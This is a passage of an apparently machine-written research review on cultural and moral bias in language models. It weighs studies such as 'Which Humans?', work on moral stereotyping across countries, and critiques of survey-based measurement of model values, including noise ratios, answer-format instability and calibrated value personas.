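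Wedgwood and colleagues say the models have a "coarse but directionally useful cultural schema". That seems about right, and it would help to explain Tao and colleagues' results too. A model that gives secular, liberal answers by default can get much closer to Jordanians' answers just by knowing roughly that they are religious and socially conservative. Knowing roughly what Finns are like helps it little, because it already answers much as they do.

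### Moral stereotyping

Atari, who led the "Which Humans?" study, has since worked on this second question. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Atari, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. The researchers asked models to estimate the moral values of the average person in each of 48 countries and compared the estimates with a survey of 90,802 people (93,198 in the preprint).

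Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes the procedure. The questionnaire covers six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. People rated statements about each from one to five, and the researchers weighted their answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were among the OpenAI models that estimated the same ratings, ten times per question, which produced 103,680 answers. The overall error for a country is the distance between the two moral profiles,

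D = √[Σ_k (m_k − h_k)²]

where m_k is the model's estimate for value k and h_k the human average.

The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among the six values, the preprint's abstract singles out care as overestimated and purity as underestimated. Dolan adds that the models overestimated authority in Western countries and underestimated equality in most countries. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the study, singles out the Middle East.

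The models tended to underrate concern with purity, particularly in less Western regions. This is slightly unusual for a stereotype, since a Western cliché about Morocco would presumably exaggerate that concern. The pattern looks more like favouritism towards a familiar group, with its members portrayed as more moral than they are.

Further tests make it unlikely that the result was caused by the English prompts or by the choice of questionnaire. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. The pattern also appeared with a second questionnaire, which is based on the idea that morality is a set of ways to cooperate and had data from 63 countries in 29 languages. The researchers ran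 similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

Role-play does not explain the gap either, since the researchers asked for predictions, the wording that Wedgwood and colleagues found usually works best. It is less clear how much of the gap concerns morality. Some populations choose the top of a rating scale more readily than others, whatever the question, and a model that missed this habit would appear to underrate all their values. This habit would not affect the correlations in "Which Humans?", but those correlations could not have revealed a general underestimate either. The human participants also took the main survey online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries.

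The main models are old (GPT-4o dates from May 2024), so the size of these errors may be quite different in the models of late 2026. Wedgwood and colleagues did not repeat the moral questionnaire, but their results make it plausible that newer models still have uneven knowledge of other countries. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. That advice looks sound for estimates of moral values in poorly studied countries until somebody shows that newer models do better.

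### Better averages, too little variety

Two things explain why the moral study seems to conflict with GPT-4o's excellent fit to Jordan on the Inglehart-Welzel map. A model can do well on the map by knowing familiar contrasts between countries, such as how religious they are. A prompt can also make the average answer for a country more accurate while giving a worse picture of its people.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a country's people rate the importance of religion 4 out of 4 and 40% rate it 1, for an average of 2.8. A model that always answers 1 by default misses the average by 1.8. If it always answers 4 when told to respond as someone from that country, it misses by only 1.2. The score has improved, but the model's answers no longer represent the secular 40%.

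Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found both problems in current models. When they asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to answer as a typical human, its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries on the map. Country prompts moved its answers towards each target country, but consistently not far enough. Many of the 2,000 simulated respondents they sampled per prompt landed on exactly the same points, while real respondents were spread widely across the map.

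Their remedy is to give the model a description of a person's values instead of a nationality. They took individual WVS respondents, turned each one's answers to the map's questions into a short description, and had the model answer other survey questions as that person. Averaging the model's answers over many such people gives a prediction for the country. Across 12 models and ten countries, this usually reduced the error in the average answer, most of all for countries such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest further difference.

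The simulated answers were still too uniform, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. If the model gives answer k, with value r_k on the scale, a probability p_k, the corrected probability is

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β r_k)

A value of T above 1 spreads the probability over more answers. This alone would usually pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so β tilts the distribution to restore the original average. For example, if a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 2%, 7%, 80% and 10%, the average is 3.96. Setting T to 3 lowers the average to about 3.5. The tilt brings it back to 3.96, and the probabilities become roughly 3%, 6%, 14%, 45% and 32%. With T fitted on other questions, the corrected answers were about as varied as people's.

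This method works well for extending an existing survey to new questions. But it suggests that the models don't know much about Ghana, because it supplies Ghanaians' values from real interviews. The models could work out what a person with given values would think about something else, but the word "Ghana" was a poor substitute for those values. The method doesn't help with a country that nobody has surveyed.

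### Knowledge that models do not use

Most people ask chatbots for advice about matters such as their parents or their job, not to impersonate a nation, so it matters whether knowledge of a culture affects ordinary advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas on subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. The prompts covered ten countries, in seven languages according to the abstract and nine according to the list of countries. Two other models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted from the ratings a World Values Survey benchmark rescaled to the same range.

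The average difference was +0.76, which the paper interprets to mean that the advice was more individualist than local values. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85. Japan was the exception, at −0.43, which the paper attributes to outdated stereotypes of the Japanese as group-minded.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The benchmark for each dilemma is a single survey question, and the question numbers do not match their labels. Jeripity Venkata lists Q75 as a question about gender roles and Q45 as one about divorce. Wedgwood and colleagues, who used the same survey wave, class Q75 under trust in institutions and Q45 under traditional authority. Q75 asks about confidence in universities. Unless the numbers are misprints, the study compared advice about married women's careers with opinions of universities.

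The design has other problems. A model that gave everyone identical advice would seem most individualist for Nigeria, where the benchmark is lowest, and collectivist for Japan, where it is highest, even if it had no stereotype of either country. The two judging models agreed only moderately (r = .575). The Nigerian prompts were all in English, so the one-third that named no country contained no hint that the user was Nigerian.

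The comparisons between prompts do not depend on the benchmark. Replies were less individualist when the user named a country than in the English baseline with no country. When the user also wrote in the local language, Claude's advice became slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. So the models adapt their advice, but the study cannot show whether they adapt it enough.

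Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence on everyday behaviour in *The Culture Within*. They wrote 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a present in front of the guest. They tested three fairly small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. When no country was named, the models' free-form advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7–9 points.

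The researchers then measured how much naming a country in the prompt changed a model's internal state, the long list of numbers it has computed just before it starts to answer. Naming the United States changed this state least in all three models, as would happen if the United States were already their default. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it tended to improve the advice (correlations of .49 to .65). Naming countries with similar WVS answers also tended to produce similar internal states, though the correlations were modest, from .28 to .52. These results independently support the American default described in "Which Humans?" and show that the models have learned something about how other countries differ.

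A false statement in the prompt can override what a model has learned about a country's norms. When a prompt named the country but stated a false norm for it, the share of suitable advice fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than when the prompt gave no information. Arif and colleagues then blocked access to the false statement as the models answered. Llama's share of suitable answers rose from 18% to 58%, and Gemma's from 14% to 67%, almost exactly the same as when the prompt stated no norm.

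The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, a website of country profiles, and describe what people in a country generally do. A model that has learned the same generalisations will do well on this test even if it does not capture how much Indonesians differ from one another.

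## Tests of whether survey answers measure a model's values

A survey answer is useful evidence about a person because most people would give much the same answer a week later, or with the options in reverse order. "Which Humans?" and the studies that followed it assume that language models are similarly consistent. Since 2024, several research groups have tested that assumption. Most of their objections concern the survey method in general, and some weaken other studies more than "Which Humans?".

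### Answers that change with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which does not cite "Which Humans?". They changed only the presentation, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between countries in people's answers.

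They found similar instability in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated the results. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had much smaller effects. Asking for reasons is a substantive change, though, since a model that reasons first may judge the letters better.

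Other tests had similar results. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran more than 167,000 simulations with WVS questions, using nine models and ten changes to the wording or the answer options. These changes affected the models' answers in ways that resemble known habits of human respondents. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers corrected for this by shuffling the options, the answers became almost uniformly random.

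That last result could be a serious problem for "Which Humans?", because a model that answers at random will look closest to whichever population has the most evenly spread answers, regardless of the model's values. But the census survey mostly covers circumstances such as income and housing, which a model doesn't have. On questions of opinion, models trained on human feedback often give answers that are far from random, as Anthropic's model did on sex between unmarried adults.

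The use of 262 variables also gives "Which Humans?" some protection against the effects of question format. If a format randomly raises some answers and lowers others, the errors partly cancel and are unlikely to produce a steady decline in similarity with cultural distance (the correlation of −.70). A consistent bias, such as choosing the first option, would not cancel, and could create a false resemblance to rich countries if their typical answers happened to come first. Without the survey prompt, readers cannot tell whether Atari and colleagues guarded against this.

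Khan and colleagues next tested whether a few cultural traits predict the rest. Each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey on behalf of 13 countries. The researchers grouped the countries using all six of Hofstede's traits, and then again using fewer. With only a few traits, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, but the same was true of real people's scores. The result is a good reason not to judge a culture from a handful of questions, but it gives little reason to think models are less coherent than people. It is more relevant to Tao and colleagues' ten questions than to "Which Humans?".

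In a third test, Khan and colleagues had the models answer as if they were people from 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a population's was 6.14 times the average distance between two populations' answers. When software tuned the prompts on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. They conclude that people from any other country are a better proxy for a population than a model is.

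Part of this gap probably arises because a population's answer is presumably an average, while a model has to choose one option. If two countries averaged 0.45 and 0.55, to use invented figures, they would be 0.10 apart. On a four-point scale, a model can only answer 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so its answer, like that of any citizen of either country, would be at least 0.12 from both averages.

Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they made GPT-4o choose a side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that every time, for all 11 countries. It is hard to know which result is closer to GPT-4o's real preferences, if it has any, since neutrality is also what a company would train a model to express. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their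 designs in advance, and they say they have not shown that survey evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

### Noise on the map of values

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, do name "Which Humans?", among studies that drew conclusions about models' cultures without first checking the reliability of the measurements. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

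NSR(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q)

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the researchers repeated one prompt ten times. σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, which varied the tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and the description of the respondent (such as "a typical person"). σ_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

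The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored (42%). The other three pairs had no score because the model refused to answer. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise is a strict choice. If each were 0.6 and the signal 1, adding them would give a failing ratio of 1.2, while the usual formula for independent errors, √(0.6² + 0.6²), would give a passing ratio of 0.85.

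The table shows six of the models. The coordinates come from the neutral instructions, with higher numbers meaning more self-expressive and more secular.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular values | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
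| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 90% |

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map and Qwen2.5-3B by 0.11. Mistral-7B's shift is comparable to the distance between some countries. A question with a good average ratio can also get inconsistent answers from individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, although that question was among the more reliable overall.

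Researchers could not place two models on the map because the models refused to answer some questions. Llama3.1-8B refused to answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. These questions are among those that best separate cultures, so researchers cannot treat refusals as randomly missing data. If companies train models to avoid contested subjects more often, the map will become less useful for studying those models.

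The noise ratio tests whether models can be told apart from each other, not whether they are closer as a group to Western countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 models all average about 8 out of 10 on the acceptability of abortion, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between them and noise of 0.3 within each. Every model fails the test, with a ratio of 1.5, even though all of them are clearly far from a country that averages 3. A test of a claim like the one in "Which Humans?" would compare the noise with differences between countries.

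Despite the noise, all ten models that could be placed were in the self-expressive half of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad regard this as a robust replication of Western bias. They point out that the models' average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models. But the individual models were widely scattered. Only GPT-4o and Yi-6B were within one unit of the earlier position, and on the secular axis the models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96. The shared lean towards self-expression is well supported, but the evidence that each model is near the English-speaking and Protestant countries is much weaker.

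Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the bias may come less from training data than from the survey, a short set of English questions whose answers researchers reduce to two dimensions. They argue that if training text determined a model's position, models for non-Western users should move towards those users. But the Chinese Qwen models stayed in the self-expressive half. AceGPT had a missing answer, and when the researchers filled it in with the middle of the scale, only as an illustration, the model's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, not the Arab world.

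This is only weak evidence against the training-data explanation, because AceGPT's developers added Arabic text to an existing model and Qwen's training text is not purely Chinese. The language of the questions is a more promising explanation, since Han and Liu found that answers cluster by language more than by model. But when Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) collected one model's civic and moral judgements in several languages, the judgements still matched those of WEIRD populations best. Arif and colleagues also found an English-speaking default in ordinary advice about social norms, without using survey questions, which a flaw in one questionnaire would not easily explain.

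### Resemblance to no human group

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues agree that models are poor substitutes for human respondents, but reject the usual explanation that models favour certain social groups. They report that a model's answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary little, and that the bias changes randomly from one topic to the next. A model might resemble one population on religion and another on trade unions. They call this "machine bias". In a 2024 talk, *Biais Humain, Biais Machine*, their co-author Ollion had asked whether language models are WEIRD.

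If the bias were wholly random, a model's overall similarity to a country should not vary consistently with the country's wealth or culture. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose Values Prevail?*, citing both "Which Humans?" and the preprint of *Machine Bias*. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 WVS questions on social values and compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories. The higher a population scored on each of the five components of WEIRD, the better the model matched it. When Qi and colleagues considered all five together, only being rich and being Western still predicted a better match, and being rich was the stronger predictor.

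This supports the claim of WEIRD bias, but when the prompt named each country, the model also matched East Asian populations and Russia relatively well. The importance of income is consistent with Atari and colleagues' correlation of .85, and makes it more likely that the much weaker link Zhou and colleagues found came from their method. But Qi and colleagues used an old model, because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more often and put extreme probabilities on single answers.

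The two accounts are compatible if the randomness is only partial. A model can be wrong in a different direction on every topic and still lean slightly towards rich countries on average. "Which Humans?" found a similar pattern across six groups of questions, which counts against a bias that changes completely with the topic but does not rule out large errors on individual questions.

In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave four American models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) a questionnaire on nine cultural values, scored from 1 to 7, and compared their scores with those of Americans in a study published in 2004. The models differed significantly from the Americans on all nine values, which seems at first to contradict the idea of an American default. On performance orientation, or how far a society rewards excellence, the models averaged 2.35 and the Americans 6.14.

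A gap this large is suspicious. In the paper's sample question, 1 means "strongly agree" with a statement in favour of order and consistency, so a low rating indicates a strong preference for order. Karinshak and colleagues write that the ratings needed no further scoring. If most questions run the same way, the American models' scores are reversed. Subtracting them from 8 would change 2.35 to 5.65 and put the models' score for institutional collectivism at 4.17, exactly the American figure. But the same correction would make the four Chinese models fit Chinese respondents worse, so reversed scoring is only a suspicion.

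Karinshak and colleagues attribute their results partly to how models use rating scales. The Chinese model GLM-4 gave high ratings on all nine values, and GPT-3.5 gave low ones. When the researchers instead asked the models open questions and had other models score the replies, the gap on performance orientation shrank from 3.8 points to 1.6, and the American models no longer differed from Americans on assertiveness.

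Even a large, real gap would not refute "Which Humans?", because the paper compares distances and also found GPT to be an outlier from all human populations on two dimensions.

### Treating a model as a respondent

In a chapter of *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson criticises nearly all World Values Survey studies of language models for treating a model as a single respondent. A model's answer can depend heavily on how a question is worded. LaMDA, an early Google model, described a close and loving family when asked how important family is, but said it was not close to its mother when asked how *unimportant* family is. Johnson lists "Which Humans?" among the studies that did not use sets of paraphrased prompts, use the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, or correct for a model's tendency to favour certain answers.

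The criticism about probabilities is weak against "Which Humans?", because 1,000 responses per question give a good estimate of them. The criticism about paraphrases is stronger, because repeating one prompt, even 1,000 times, cannot show how its wording affects the answers. Johnson's table also wrongly lists Durmus and colleagues as not using probabilities and Tao and colleagues as not using sets of prompts. Johnson identifies the unspecified model in "Which Humans?" as GPT-3.5.

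Johnson developed a rival method, the World Values Benchmark, at Google in 2022. It calculates the probability a model gives each answer to a survey question, using six to 20 paraphrases of the question. It then averages the results, adjusts for the model's general preference for some answers, and compares the distribution with each country's. Johnson found that the answers of LaMDA and its successor, PaLM, closely matched Americans' on abortion and religion. But on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the tested model's answers were closest to Russia's and Vietnam's and furthest from the Netherlands'. Boelaert and colleagues describe this kind of inconsistency.

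On the Inglehart-Welzel map, the models' overall position was near Spain and Luxembourg. A more careful method gave a less American result but still placed the models among rich Western democracies. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because Google has withdrawn the models.

People's answers to different questions are also correlated, which averages don't show. For instance, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, which lists "Which Humans?" in its review of earlier work, Libovický (2026) tested whether models reproduce such correlations. Four fairly small models repeatedly answered 143 WVS questions, completing the whole questionnaire in each conversation. Libovický calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions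 correlated across conversations, and compared these correlations with those among real respondents.

When Libovický had the model Mistral reason before answering and sampled its replies at random, its average answers came very close to Americans'. The mean squared difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. But its table of correlations between answers was 1.62 away from the Americans', while any two countries' tables were only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Its answers were too strongly correlated with each other. When Libovický took the most likely next word each time instead of sampling, the difference in average answers rose to 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

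Atari and colleagues used sampling, which Libovický recommends, so this last problem should not affect their results. But comparing average answers, as they did, cannot show whether a model's opinions are related to one another as people's are. Abdurahman and colleagues, who include Atari, make a similar criticism. Their paper reports that GPT-3.5's answers lack variety and, according to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, that they fail to reproduce the relationships between psychological traits found in people. These are strong reasons not to replace human participants with a model, but they matter less to the narrower question of which countries' average answers are closest to a model's.

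In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that survey statistics do not capture what a group regards as its own culture. Portuguese people of every level of education enjoy fado, for example, so comparing opinions by education would miss it. They criticize two other survey studies, including AlKhamissi and colleagues' work on Egypt and the United States, and do not cite "Which Humans?".

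As an alternative to values surveys, Branco and colleagues wrote 327 factual questions in Portuguese that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, such as who the first king was, without naming the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% correctly, and 78% when instructed to assume a Portuguese context. This is good evidence that a model's default context can hide what it knows, much as Arif and colleagues found for social norms. But the test measures knowledge, and a model could answer every question correctly while giving an American's opinions on divorce. Branco and colleagues are right that a values survey leaves out much of a culture, but "Which Humans?" makes claims about values and psychology, and a values survey is a reasonable place to start for those.
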